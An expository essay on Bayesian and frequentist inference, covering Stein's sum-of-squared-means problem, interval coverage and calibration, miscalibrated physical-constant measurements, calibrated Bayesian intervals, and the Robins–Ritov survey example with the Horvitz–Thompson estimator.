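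A hierarchical prior covers many similar parameters, and the analyst learns its spread from the data. Here the analyst treats the 100 means as draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown variance τ². The observations then have variance 1 + τ². If their squares average only 1, τ² must be close to zero, and so must the means.

Given τ², the posterior for μᵢ is normal with mean wxᵢ and variance w, where w = τ²/(1 + τ²), so the posterior mean of T is w²S + 100w. Setting w = 1 gives S + 100, as the flat prior does, and setting w = 0 gives zero. The analyst also puts a prior on w, which in the table is flat between 0 and 1. The figures in brackets are the standard deviation of the sampling distribution for the simple estimate and of the posterior for the rest.

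| Method | Squares add to 100 (true T = 0) | Squares add to 200 (true T = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple estimate, S − 100 | 0 (14.1) | 100 (24.5) |
| Flat prior on each mean | 200 (24.5) | 300 (31.6) |
| Normal prior, standard deviation 10 | 197 (24.2) | 295 (31.2) |
| Hierarchical prior | 12 (9.7) | 98 (24.2) |

The hierarchical prior works well for the sum but fails for another question Efron raised. Suppose 99 of the observations are ordinary noise around zero and the other is 10. The sensible estimate of the largest mean is about 10, which the flat prior gives. The hierarchical prior gives a w of about 0.49, so it shrinks the large observation by the same factor as the noise and estimates the largest mean at 4.9.

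Bhadra and colleagues recommend the horseshoe prior, which gives each mean its own scale as well as one shared by all the means. It shrinks small observations strongly and leaves large ones almost alone. In their simulation of the single large observation, its estimate of the largest mean was 9.9. They also estimated the sum of the squared means in simulations where the true value was 100. When one mean was 10 and the rest were zero, the horseshoe gave 97, a prior with only a common scale gave 80, and a vague normal prior gave 278. When all the means were 1, the horseshoe gave 92 and the common-scale prior gave 110.

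Another fix is to construct a prior for the quantity of interest. Under a flat prior on the means, the density of r = √T grows like r⁹⁹. The reference prior for T divides by this factor, so r has a flat prior. Bernardo concludes that no single default prior works for a whole model, because the right prior depends on which quantity the researcher wants to know.

One can also keep the normal prior and summarise the posterior differently. Evans and Shakhatreh (2014), in *Consistency of Bayesian Estimates for the Sum of Squared Normal Means*, study an estimate that picks the value whose density increases by the largest factor from prior to posterior. This cancels the extra weight the prior puts on large sums. If the squares add up to 100, the estimate is 0.

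### Who finds the fault

A critic can answer that each repair came from someone who had analysed the model. The analyst has to know that the default fails for sums of squares, then choose a replacement that suits the question. Bernardo himself says that users of such priors are too often "not precisely aware of the implications". *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, III. Marginalization* (2023) argues that the rules for reducing many parameters to one quantity are not reliable by themselves, and that the analyst must think about the particular target.

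Simulation makes the fault easy to miss. After software has drawn thousands of values of the 100 means from the posterior, one line of code can square and add them. The resulting histogram is smooth and centred on 200, with no visible sign of a problem.

Liu and Wasserman take the objection further, arguing that a prior chosen to express beliefs will not, in general, give good long-run performance, and that anyone who chooses a prior to reproduce the frequentist answer might as well use the frequentist method. In *Frasian Inference* (2011), Wasserman describes a related problem with an infinite sequence of means, where the priors with the best worst-case accuracy are "quite strange and unnatural" and nobody uses them in practice.

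The hierarchical prior partly escapes this dilemma, because it doesn't merely copy the simple estimate. When all the means are zero, S − 100 is negative slightly more than half the time, although the sum of squares it estimates can't be. The hierarchical posterior never includes negative values. A person can also believe in this prior. If the 100 quantities are of a similar kind, such as the effects of one drug in 100 hospitals, it is reasonable to expect them to have similar sizes without knowing that size.

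As in the weighing problem, a Bayesian can find the fault by examining the prior. She could draw 100 means from the wide prior, add up their squares, get about 10,000 and see that the prior was absurd. Predictive checks, which compare simulated data with real or plausible data, work similarly. But she has to think to check the sum, because checking the means one at a time would not have revealed the fault. Stein's example therefore supports the critics' complaint about default priors.

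### Model assumptions as priors

The strongest reply to the critics is that they use priors too. Greenland quotes George Box, who wrote in 1980 that it is "impossible logically to distinguish between model assumptions and the prior distribution". In the coin example, the frequentist assumes before seeing any data that θ is the same on every toss. Box thought traditional theory allowed only two states of mind, complete certainty and complete uncertainty, and the frequentist here is certain that θ is constant but completely uncertain about its value.

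Greenland argues that everybody uses priors but most people call them models. A typical regression in epidemiology assumes that the effects of several variables add up on some scale. Eight variables have 247 possible interactions of two or more variables, and twenty have more than a million. An additive model sets them all to zero, which is equivalent to a prior that puts all its probability on that single point. Greenland says that this may do little harm to estimates of a population average, but it can be deadly when a doctor predicts the risk for one patient whose medicines interact. He therefore rejects Efron's description of Bayesians as the more aggressive modellers, because he thinks the most aggressive step is to fix an unknown at zero and forget about it.

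*Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, written in March 2026, extends the argument to the choice of model. A researcher who calls the assumptions "reasonable" has judged, before the analysis, that they are credible enough to use. Stating this judgement in words leaves the prior in place but "unformalized". Gelman and Hennig list seven kinds of outside information that enter an analysis, including which variables to adjust for and how to treat outliers. Only one of these, numerical information about particular parameters, is usually called prior information.

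Kadane (2020) points to random-effects models, in which a frequentist studying school classes might give each child's parameter a probability distribution and average over it. He asks why, if that is acceptable, priors should not be used elsewhere.

One answer is that a class contains many children, so the researcher can estimate the distribution of their parameters from the data and see whether it fits, as the hierarchical prior did with the 100 means. Matloff accepts this use, which statisticians call empirical Bayes. But a single coin has only one chance of heads, θ. Even if a million tosses showed that θ was almost exactly 0.7, we couldn't tell whether a flat prior or the gently humped Beta(2, 2) was the better choice, because their densities at 0.7 are close (1 and 1.26). Overconfident priors are easier to catch. If θ turned out to be 0.9, it would lie eight standard deviations from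 the centre of Beta(50, 50).

By contrast, the researcher can check the assumption that θ is constant by comparing early and late tosses among the same million. So Box's argument doesn't show that the two kinds of assumption are equally risky. Calling them both priors doesn't distinguish the ones the data can correct from the ones it can't.

But many model assumptions are also hard to check. When Matloff gave approximate normality as an example of a checkable assumption, Harrell replied that checking it takes a surprisingly large sample. Eight yes-or-no variables divide people into 256 groups, so a study of 1,000 people has an average of about four in each, far too few to test all the interactions. In an observational study, where researchers don't decide who receives the treatment, the usual analysis also assumes that no unmeasured factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. Collecting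 more data of the same kind cannot confirm this assumption.

For such cases, Greenland wants researchers to replace the hidden certainty with an explicit prior and try a range of plausible alternatives. He admits that the result is "no more than a rough guess", and he gives little weight to priors that do not come from observed frequencies or measurements. Expert opinion is a doubtful substitute because, according to *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability*, it can inherit publication bias and conflicts of interest from the literature, and a strong enough prior can largely determine the result in advance.

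Greenland tests an expert's prior by translating it into the data that would justify it. If a rare outcome occurs eight times in each of a trial's two equal groups, the estimated effect on the log scale is zero with a variance of 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/4, so the trial contains the same information as a normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.1 is equivalent to 200 cases in each group. An expert who proposes that prior should be able to explain what experience provides as much information as those 400 cases.

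## Checking intervals against repeated use

If an expert's prior carries as much weight as 400 cases, it will narrow her final interval whether or not her experience was reliable. Critics who demand long-run checks want to know how often such intervals miss the true value. There are two ways to count the misses, and an interval can do well by one and badly by the other.

### Coverage and calibration

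Coverage is how often a procedure's intervals contain the true value θ when the experiment is repeated with θ fixed. A procedure therefore has a separate coverage for each possible θ, and a 95% confidence procedure must reach 95% for every θ.

Calibration compares stated probabilities with outcomes across many cases. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, call meteorology the classic example of good calibration, and point out that forecasters make many similar predictions and soon learn the outcomes. Similarly, a collection of 95% intervals for different quantities is calibrated if 95% of them contain the true value of their quantity.

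Suppose an observation x is normal with mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance ½, so the 95% credible interval is x/2 ± 1.96 × √½, or x/2 ± 1.386. To find its coverage, write x as θ + z, where z is the error. The difference between θ and the centre of the interval is θ − (θ + z)/2 = (θ − z)/2, so the interval contains θ exactly when z lies between θ − 2.772 and θ + 2.772. Since z is standard normal, the coverage is Φ(θ + 2.772) − Φ(θ − 2.772), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u.

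| True θ | Coverage of the 95% credible interval | Prior probability of a value at least this far from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 100% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 32% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 4.6% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 0.27% |
| 4 | 11.0% | 0.006% |

The coverage is poor where the prior puts little probability, but averaged over the prior it is exactly 95%. If θ and z are independent standard normal variables, (θ − z)/2 has variance ½, so it lies within 1.96 × √½ of zero 95% of the time. If someone used this interval on many quantities that followed the prior, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. That share would fall to 78% if the quantities had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, and to 62% if they had a standard deviation of 3.

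The standard confidence interval, x ± 1.96, has 95% coverage at every θ, so it is right 95% of the time in any collection of problems. But it is 41% wider than the Bayesian interval, and it can be badly calibrated for particular observations. Suppose the quantities follow the prior and we look only at the cases where x = 3. The confidence interval is then 1.04 to 4.96, but it contains θ in only 74% of these cases, because an observation of 3 usually comes from a smaller θ and a large error. The intervals for observations near zero contain θ more than 99% of the time, which brings the overall coverage back to 95%.

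### Wasserman and Gelman on guarantees

Wasserman (2008) concluded that "in science, coverage matters" in *Comment on Article by Gelman*, a reply to the article in which Gelman invented an anti-Bayesian critic. He says he began writing it just after meeting some particle physicists who wanted intervals with guaranteed coverage. He argued that physicists will eventually know many of the quantities they estimate very precisely, and can then count how many of the old intervals were right. He predicted that 95% frequentist intervals would achieve their stated coverage and that Bayesian ones generally would not.

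Some frequentist guarantees need very few assumptions. Wasserman gives the example of estimating an entire distribution by the proportion of observations at or below each value. If there are n independent observations, the probability that this estimate is off by more than ε anywhere is at most 2e^(−2nε²), whatever the distribution. With 1,000 observations, the estimate is within 4.3 percentage points of the truth everywhere at least 95% of the time. He asked why anyone would want a Bayesian estimate without such a guarantee.

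Gelman (2008), in *Rejoinder*, answered that the simple estimate works well for the median but may fail for the top 1% of a distribution, which insurers need to know about. The guarantee doesn't help them, because its margin of 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 claims leaves no upper limit on the size that only one claim in a hundred exceeds. An insurer, whether Bayesian or frequentist, has to assume something about the shape of the tail.

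Gelman also disputed the claim that only frequentist methods have good coverage. He cited a 1998 paper by Alan Agresti and Brent Coull on estimating a proportion, in which simple intervals built around estimates such as (x + 1)/(n + 2), the posterior mean from a flat prior, had better long-run properties than the exact method. For ten tosses of the coin, one can calculate coverage by adding up the probabilities of the results whose intervals contain θ, once with the exact intervals and once with the middle 95% of each flat-prior posterior.

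| True θ | Coverage, exact interval | Coverage, flat-prior interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| 0.7 | 98.9% | 92.4% |
| 0.9 | 98.7% | 93.0% |
| 0.98 | 98.4% | 81.7% |
| Average over all θ from 0 to 1 | about 98% | 95% |

The exact intervals are wider than they need to be for most coins. After seven heads, the exact interval is 0.59 wide and the flat-prior interval is 0.50 wide. But for very lopsided coins, the flat-prior interval contains θ much less than 95% of the time, and almost never when θ is above 0.998. Gelman's example shows that a Bayesian interval can come closer to its stated level on average, but someone who insists on at least 95% coverage for every coin still has a reason to use the exact method.

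His more general objection is that frequentist guarantees depend on the model and, except in special cases, on nuisance parameters. Gelman added that scientists also want other things from an interval, such as that an interval for a variance exclude negative values.

### The physical constants

Gelman also pointed out that researchers had already made the kind of count Wasserman proposed, and that the published intervals had not done well. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 1986, reprinted 2002) discusses some famous failures. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron was off by 0.6%, or three of his standard deviations, because he relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air. Six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate results differed from their average by about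 seven standard deviations.

To see how typical such failures were, they examined past measurements of fundamental constants such as the speed of light. For each constant they calculated a "surprise index", which Hammitt and Shlyakhter explain is the share of new results that fell more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old one. If the old uncertainties had been accurate, this share would have been about 2%, but it ranged from about 10% to 40%. According to *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, the error bars were too small for every constant in this part of the study except one, a ratio that physicists expected to equal one. Its measurements clustered so closely around one that there was only a 1 in 200 chance of such agreement, which suggests that the expectation had influenced the results.

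Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, did a much larger study, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He paired measurements of the same quantity and compared the difference in each pair with its combined uncertainty. If the errors were normal and the uncertainties correct, 4.6% of pairs would differ by more than twice their combined uncertainty. The figure was 22% for seven physical constants, with 320 measurements between them, 18% for medical trials, and 16% for particle physics, the field Wasserman had in mind. Differences of more than five times the combined uncertainty should occur about once in two million pairs, but they occurred in 2.4% of the particle physics pairs and 7.8% of those for constants.

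Bailey's figures describe how much measurements disagree with each other, not how often their intervals contain the true value, but they are hard to reconcile with Wasserman's prediction. The best particle data come closer to that prediction. For the properties of stable particles, 9% of pairs of measurements differed by more than two units, and measurements since 2000 had fewer extreme disagreements than older ones.

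Physicists often have to estimate possible instrument faults by judgement, and no theorem guarantees that such judgements are right. A defender of frequentist methods could therefore say that many of these uncertainties were not purely frequentist, but that supports Gelman's point, because the guarantee covers only the errors included in the model. Bailey gives an example from the Large Electron Positron collider near Geneva. For its first five years, nobody realised that current leaking from the local electric railway was flowing through the accelerator's vacuum pipe and altering its magnetic field, which affected measurements of the Z boson's mass.

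Collecting more data makes this kind of problem worse. Suppose an instrument has a hidden bias equal to one standard error. The usual 95% interval then covers the truth 83% of the time. If the physicist takes four times as many readings, the standard error halves but the bias stays the same, so the bias is now two standard errors and coverage falls to 48%.

Gelman conceded that Bayesian intervals would probably have missed too often as well, since they depend on the same models. Priors based on expert judgement are also likely to be too narrow. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when experts and lay people state distributions for quantities that can later be checked, typically 20% to 45% of the true values fall outside the ranges meant to contain 98% of them.

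### When the long run misleads

Intervals that miss too often are clearly a problem, but methods with good long-run properties can also give absurd answers. Gelman's example is estimating a woman's height θ from her mother's height y. Mothers' and daughters' heights both average 160 centimetres, with equal standard deviations and a correlation of 0.5. If the mother is 170 centimetres tall, the usual estimate for the daughter is 160 + 0.5 × 10 = 165 centimetres.

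This estimate is biased in the technical sense. Women who are 180 centimetres tall have mothers who average 170, so the estimate for these women averages 165. An unbiased estimate has to average θ for women of each height θ, and the formula that does this is 160 + 2(y − 160). For a mother of 170 centimetres it gives 180, doubling the mother's difference from the average instead of halving it. The typical error of this unbiased estimate is twice that of the usual one. Gelman stresses that no statistician would use it, and presents it as a warning about the principle of unbiasedness.

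Requiring coverage at every θ has a similar drawback here. If the standard deviation of heights is 6 centimetres and a mother is 170 centimetres tall, an interval for her daughter's height centred on the unbiased estimate has to run from about 160 to 200 centimetres to have 95% coverage for daughters of every height. Yet the middle 95% of daughters of mothers that tall are between 155 and 175 centimetres. Frequentists would use the shorter interval too, because the distribution of heights is a fact about a population, but they and Bayesians disagree when nobody has measured the population.

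A confidence interval can exclude every possible value. If a physicist measures a quantity that cannot be negative and gets −2.5 with a standard error of 1, the usual 95% interval runs from −4.46 to −0.54. When the true value is zero, the interval falls entirely below zero in 2.5% of experiments. The procedure still has 95% coverage, because these cases are among the 5% of intervals that miss the true value. A Bayesian with a flat prior on the possible values would report that the quantity is below 0.92 with 95% probability.

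Wasserman (2006), in *Frequentist Bayes is Objective*, agrees that such intervals are a problem but doesn't think they discredit coverage. He calls coverage "necessary but not sufficient" and suggests also requiring that the interval never be too short for the accuracy of the estimate. He also compares a career of subjective analyses with poor coverage to one of analyses that have good coverage but ignore subjective information, and thinks the first would be hard to defend. The choice is less stark than it looks, because someone whose subjective analyses kept failing would have good reason to change them.

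The statistician David Cox raised a harder problem in 1958. In a version with convenient numbers, a laboratory has a good instrument with a standard error of 1 and a poor one with a standard error of 10. The experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose between them and knows which one she used. For a measurement x, the obvious 95% interval is x ± 1.96 with the good instrument and x ± 19.6 with the poor one, so the average half-width is 10.8.

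She can get shorter intervals overall if the 95% only has to hold on average over both outcomes of the coin toss. Widening the good instrument's interval a little raises its coverage well above 95%, which lets her shorten the poor one's by much more. The shortest intervals on average are x ± 2.7 for the good instrument and x ± 16.8 for the poor one. Their coverage is 99.4% and 90.6%, which averages 95%, and the mean half-width falls to 9.7.

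This procedure is better over many repetitions of the whole experiment, including the coin toss. But someone who has just used the poor instrument would be wrong to report 95% confidence, because she knows that intervals from that instrument are right only 91% of the time. The good instrument she could have used has no bearing on the accuracy of her reading. *Bayesian astrostatistics* (Loredo, 2012) describes such results as valid but possibly irrelevant to the case at hand.

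The frequentist solution, which Cox recommended, is to consider only repetitions with the instrument actually used. This works because the coin toss carries no information about the quantity. It also gives x ± 1.96 or x ± 19.6, the same as a Bayesian analysis with a flat prior. The Bayesian gets there without a special rule, since the likelihood depends only on the instrument she used. In more complicated problems it can be unclear which repetitions are relevant, and frequentists have to decide. (Experiments that stop early raise a similar question.)

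Robert and Rousseau (2018), in *On Bayesian Data Analysis*, answer Wasserman with a related complaint from Harold Jeffreys. A significance test adds up the probabilities of all results at least as extreme as the observed one. Jeffreys said that such a test may therefore reject a true hypothesis because the hypothesis failed to predict results that never occurred. Cox still thought that long-run performance mattered. In 2015 he and Nancy Reid wrote that a procedure for finding regions of high probability is unacceptable if repeated use would give systematically misleading conclusions.

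### Calibrated Bayes

Many Bayesians also think intervals should be checked against repeated use. George Box, Donald Rubin and Roderick Little developed calibrated Bayes, in which the analyst uses Bayes' theorem to draw conclusions within a model and long-run frequencies to check the model and the conclusions. Gelman similarly holds that Bayesian methods produce probability statements and frequentist methods evaluate them, so one analysis can be both Bayesian and frequentist. On this view, an analyst can consistently report a credible interval and then check how often such intervals miss the true value.

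Gelman admits that he seldom calculates the frequency properties of his own methods. He usually works with hierarchical models, where the data contain many similar quantities, and he argues that this replication protects him at every level except the top one.

As with the 100 means, the analyst can then use the data to detect and correct a prior whose spread is badly wrong. The top level usually has only one set of parameters, so a bad prior there is as hard to detect as one for a single coin. Gelman acknowledges that careless priors at that level can give poor results.

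### Large samples

The prior matters less as data on a single quantity accumulate. In Robert and Rousseau's version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior from n independent observations of the same distribution approaches a normal distribution as n grows. This normal distribution is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate and has variance 1/(n × i), where i is the Fisher information in one observation. The usual frequentist interval uses the same centre and variance, so the credible interval and the frequentist interval converge. For most priors, the difference between a credible interval's coverage and its stated level shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

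In the normal example, when θ = 3, the 95% credible interval contains the true value only 41% of the time with one observation. Coverage rises to 86% with ten observations, 94% with a hundred, and 94.9% with a thousand, because more data reduce the influence of the prior, which is still just as wrong.

The theorem requires a regular model, which means roughly that the likelihood changes smoothly with the parameters and that different parameter values give different distributions for the data. It also requires a prior density that is continuous and above zero everywhere. If a coin's true θ is 0.7 but someone is certain that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6, her posterior will concentrate near 0.6 and never reach 0.7, however many tosses she sees.

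The number of parameters must also stay fixed as the data accumulate, so the theorem does not apply to the weighing problem, where every new object added an unknown weight. Robert and Rousseau note that the agreement often fails in models with a growing or infinite number of parameters. The theorem also assumes that the model is right, so it would not have helped the physicists at the collider.

### Calibrating a convenient prior

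Researchers with small samples can't rely on this theorem, and many of them choose priors for convenience. In *Calibrating Bayesian Inference*, Liu, Williams and Hannig (2025) address this situation in psychology. They say researchers there often use default priors and rarely connect them to beliefs. They think trying several priors is not enough, because an analyst can almost always find one that overturns the result.

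Each parameter value gets a plausibility score between 0 and 1. The score of θ is the largest α for which the 100(1 − α)% credible region still contains θ, so a value on the edge of the 95% region scores 0.05. A method has "Bayesian validity" if, when the parameters are drawn from the prior, the probability that the true value scores α or less is at most α. It has "frequentist validity" if the same bound holds for every fixed parameter value. Frequentist validity is the stronger condition, because a probability that is at most α for each value is also at most α when averaged over any prior.

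Replacing the posterior's score for θ with a calibrated one gives frequentist validity. The calibrated score is the probability, if θ were the true value, that the posterior's centre would be at least as far from θ as the observed centre is. If x = 3 in the normal example, the posterior is centred on 1.5 and gives θ = 4 a score of 0.0004. If θ were 4, the centre would be at least 2.5 away from it 16% of the time, so the calibrated score is 0.16. The 95% credible interval is 0.11 to 2.89, while the calibrated interval for this single parameter is 0.43 to 4.64 and has 95% coverage at every θ.

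The prior still has some influence. At x = 0, the calibrated interval is −1.64 to 1.64, narrower than the standard confidence interval of −1.96 to 1.96. At x = 3, it is slightly wider than the standard one. The analyst gains precision if her prior is about right and loses some if it is wrong, but her coverage stays the same.

In models with several parameters, the probability may depend on the nuisance parameters, so the method uses repeated simulation to find the highest such score along the whole boundary of a credible region. Liu and colleagues tested the method on regressions in which both the average and the spread of the outcome depended on the predictors. For each condition, they simulated 512 data sets of 100 observations each.

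Ordinary Bayesian inference was valid when the true parameters came from the same distribution as the prior, but it could reject the truth too often when they were fixed at particular values. This problem was worse with ten variables than with three. With ten variables, a very wide prior was sometimes worse than a narrow one for statements about all the parameters together. The calibrated version was valid in nearly every condition. In a second set of simulations, with a model that explains several measurements by one common factor, ordinary Bayesian inference was mostly valid and sometimes too cautious.

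Liu and colleagues also applied the method, with a wide prior, to data on 82 patients in hospital for depression, to see how depression scores varied with fatalism, the belief that events are predetermined. The ordinary Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence that the spread of the depression scores changed with fatalism, with a score below 0.05 for no change. After calibration, the score for no change was between 0.05 and 0.1. They concluded that a straight line with constant spread was largely adequate, and that relying on the uncalibrated analysis risked reading too much into the data.

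They recommend calibration whenever researchers use Bayesian methods pragmatically, without a prior they believe in. This is reasonable advice for the psychologist with a default prior, and it gives critics most of what they ask for while letting her keep Bayes' theorem. It applies less easily to priors based on evidence. A calibrated interval for a daughter's height would have to be equally reliable for every possible height, including heights no woman has ever reached, so it would be much wider.

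Liu and colleagues acknowledge that calibration also has drawbacks. Wider intervals make real effects harder to detect, the result can change if the analyst puts the prior on a transformed version of the parameter, and the calculation is slow for complex models. The guarantee also depends on the model for the data. Liu and colleagues argue that analysts can often test that model but can rarely test a prior. However, a test of fit would not have uncovered Millikan's faulty figure for the viscosity of air.

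## An example where the prior ignores the sampling design

A researcher may know exactly how likely her survey was to miss each person, yet this knowledge can drop out of her likelihood. In 1997, the epidemiologist James Robins and the statistician Ya'acov Ritov published an example that critics of Bayesian methods often cite, because a simple frequentist formula solves the problem and an ordinary prior gives the wrong answer.

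### A survey with known gaps

Robins and Wasserman (2012), in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, describe a simplified version of the example. Suppose a researcher draws people at random from a large population and records a long list of facts, X, about each one. She wants to know ψ, the share of the population with some medical condition. The test is expensive, so she tosses a biased coin for each person to decide whether to use it. The chance of a test, π(X), depends on X, and she knows it exactly because she chose it. Given X, the coin toss is independent of whether the person has the condition.

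Let Y be 1 for a person with the condition, let R be 1 for a person who is tested, and let both be 0 otherwise. The only unknown is θ(x), the chance that a person with the facts x has the condition. Its average over the population is ψ. Robins and Wasserman suggest imagining 100,000 facts per person and a sample of 1,000. Even twenty yes-or-no facts have more than a million combinations, so hardly any two people in the sample will have the same one. Without further assumptions, each combination has its own unknown θ(x).

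Suppose that half of the population has a 0.9 chance of having the condition and a 0.9 chance of being tested, and that both chances are 0.1 for the other half. The true ψ is 0.5. *On that example of Robins and Ritov* (Simpson, 2022) suggests that outcome and observation could be linked in this way in a telephone survey about something that is more popular with older people, who are also more likely to answer the phone. In a sample of 1,000, the expected numbers are as follows.

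| Chance of a test | People | Tested | Positive | Weight of each positive | Weighted positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 500 | 450 | 405 | 1.11 | 450 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 410 | | 500 |

Of the 500 people she tests, 82% have the condition. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians have used since 1952, corrects this by giving each positive result a weight of 1/π. Someone with a one in ten chance of a test stands for ten people like her. For a sample of n people the formula is

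ψ̂ = (1/n) Σ RᵢYᵢ/π(Xᵢ),

which gives 500/1,000 = 0.5 here. It is unbiased whatever θ is, because for people with the facts x the average of RY/π is π(x)θ(x)/π(x) = θ(x), and the average of θ(x) is ψ. The average of (RY/π)² is the average of θ/π, which is 1 in this example. Each term therefore has variance 1 − 0.5² = 0.75, and the standard error for 1,000 people is √(0.75/1,000), or about 0.027.

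The estimator also comes with a guarantee. If π is never below δ, every term lies between 0 and 1/δ, and an inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that the interval

ψ̂ ± √[ln(2/α)/(2nδ²)]

contains ψ with probability at least 1 − α, for every possible θ and every sample size. For 95% confidence, 1,000 people and a smallest π of 0.1, this is ±0.43. An interval from 0.07 to 0.93 is almost useless, and the researcher would need about 74,000 people to get the margin down to 0.05. In practice she would use the standard error, which gives ±0.054, but this relies on a normal approximation. With these numbers the approximation is rough, because about five people in the second half of the population supply a tenth of the estimate.

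Robins and Wasserman acknowledge that the simple formula has other weaknesses: it uses nothing about X except π, can be very inefficient, and can exceed 1. If everyone in the example had the condition, the estimate would average 1 with a standard error of 0.07, so it would be impossibly high about half the time. They recommend improved versions that avoid these faults.

The statistician Debabrata Basu invented a worse case for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which Datta and Polson (2022) retell in *Inverse Probability Weighting*. A circus owner wants the total weight of his 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, a typical one, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on random selection and gives Sambo a 99% chance and each of the others a chance of 1 in 4,900. If Sambo is picked, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the whole herd is barely more than his own weight. If Jumbo, the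 largest, is picked, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimates are correct on average, but every possible one is far from the true total. Robins and Ritov rule out such designs by keeping π above δ, so Basu's story isn't an objection to their example.

### How the design drops out

In the survey, a tested person with the condition contributes π(x)θ(x) to the likelihood, a tested person without it contributes π(x)[1 − θ(x)], and an untested person contributes 1 − π(x). The researcher knows every π, so the factors π(x) and 1 − π(x) don't depend on θ, and they cancel when she scales the posterior to a total probability of 1. Only θ(x) for each positive result and 1 − θ(x) for each negative one remain. If her prior for θ doesn't involve π, she would get the same posterior if she had chosen whom to test by tossing a fair coin for each person and had ended up with the same people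 and the same results.

The likelihood principle requires this. It holds that all the evidence in the data about the parameters lies in the likelihood, so two data sets with proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator violates the principle because its value changes with π.

The Bayesian's conclusion now depends on her prior for θ. Suppose there are a million combinations of facts and she gives each rate an independent flat prior. Under this prior, the average rate is almost certain to be within 0.001 of 0.5, and 500 test results hardly change that. She would report 0.5, which is correct here only by luck, because she would report the same if the true share were 0.2.

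A more sensible prior treats the rates as draws from one distribution with an unknown mean, like the hierarchical prior for the 100 means. Under this prior, the people she tests are a fair sample from that distribution. Datta and Polson describe an estimator of this kind by Longhai Li. With a flat prior on the mean, it is (positives + 1)/(tested + 2), which here gives 411/502, or 0.82, with a 95% credible interval from about 0.78 to 0.85. Datta and Polson show that in large samples it approaches ψ plus the covariance of θ and π divided by the average π, which here is 0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = 0.82. A bigger survey would therefore narrow the interval around 0.82, even though ψ is 0.5.

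A prior that ignores π can still be a reasonable statement of belief. In *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014) imagine a university that surveys its students about their academic interests, using everything in its records to choose which students to survey. A statistician wants to use the survey to estimate how many students are firstborn. If he writes down his prior and the university then tells him each student's chance of selection, he has no reason to change his beliefs about who is firstborn.

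But the same prior is very informative about the survey as a whole. If the million rates are independent draws from one distribution, and half of them belong to people with a π of 0.9 and half to people with a π of 0.1, then the rate among people likely to be tested is almost certain to be within 0.002 of the rate in the population. In the example the difference is 0.4. The prior nearly fixes this difference in advance, as the wide prior did with the sum of squared means. Linero's *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) makes this its main objection, in Bayesian terms. Linero advises Bayesians to reject such priors by default and to choose one that lets them directly control how much selection bias they expect.

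### Uniform consistency

With a million combinations and an ordinary prior, the Bayesian would eventually reach the right answer, once she had tested many people with each combination. Robins and Ritov require more, namely uniform consistency. An estimator is uniformly consistent if, for any margin of error, the largest probability over all possible θ that its error exceeds the margin goes to zero as the sample grows. A researcher can then choose in advance a sample size that will be large enough whatever the truth is. Hoeffding's interval shows that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator has this property, and Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator can have it without using π.

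Ritov and colleagues give a short argument for a closely related result. Suppose half the population has a ¾ chance of being tested and the other half has a ¼ chance, and the two halves are so finely mixed that a person's facts give no clue to which half she belongs to. In one world, everyone has a ⅝ chance of the condition. In another, each person's chance of the condition equals her chance of being tested. In both worlds the researcher tests half the sample and finds the condition in ⅝ of those she tests, because in the second world (¾ × ¾ + ¼ × ¼)/(¾ + ¼) = ⅝. The true share is ⅝ in the first world and ½ in the second. An analyst who ignores π cannot tell the worlds apart, so her answer will be off by at least 1/16 in one of them. An analyst who uses π can tell them apart, because the weighted average is ⅝ in the first world and ½ in the second.

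A Bayesian may object that the second world is very unusual. On this view, requiring good results for every θ guards against an opponent who looks at π and then chooses the most damaging θ, and few surveys have such an opponent. Stefan Harmeling and Marc Toussaint raised a similar objection in 2007, pointing out that when they chose θ and π independently, an accidental correlation between them was very unlikely.

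Ritov and colleagues answer that independence offers less protection than it seems to. Two independent random walks, which move up or down by chance at each step, usually wander far from where they started, so they tend to rise or fall together or in opposite directions. However long the walks are, their correlation is almost equally likely to fall anywhere in most of the range from −1 to 1. If the outcome and the chance of a test both vary gradually across some network of similar people, they are likely to be noticeably correlated even when neither affects the other. This answer works only if such gradual patterns exist. Harmeling and Toussaint's simulations had none, so Harmeling and Toussaint were right about those cases.

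### The Bayesian replies

The economist Christopher Sims, the Nobel laureate in Robins and Wasserman's title, proposed modelling Z = RY/π instead of the original data. In the example, Z can be 0, 1.11 or 10, and its average is ψ. With a flat prior on the probabilities of these three values, the expected counts of 590, 405 and 5 give a posterior mean of 0.51 for ψ. Robins and Wasserman agree that this works, but find it odd for a Bayesian to throw data away. The result depends on π only because Sims used π to compute Z.

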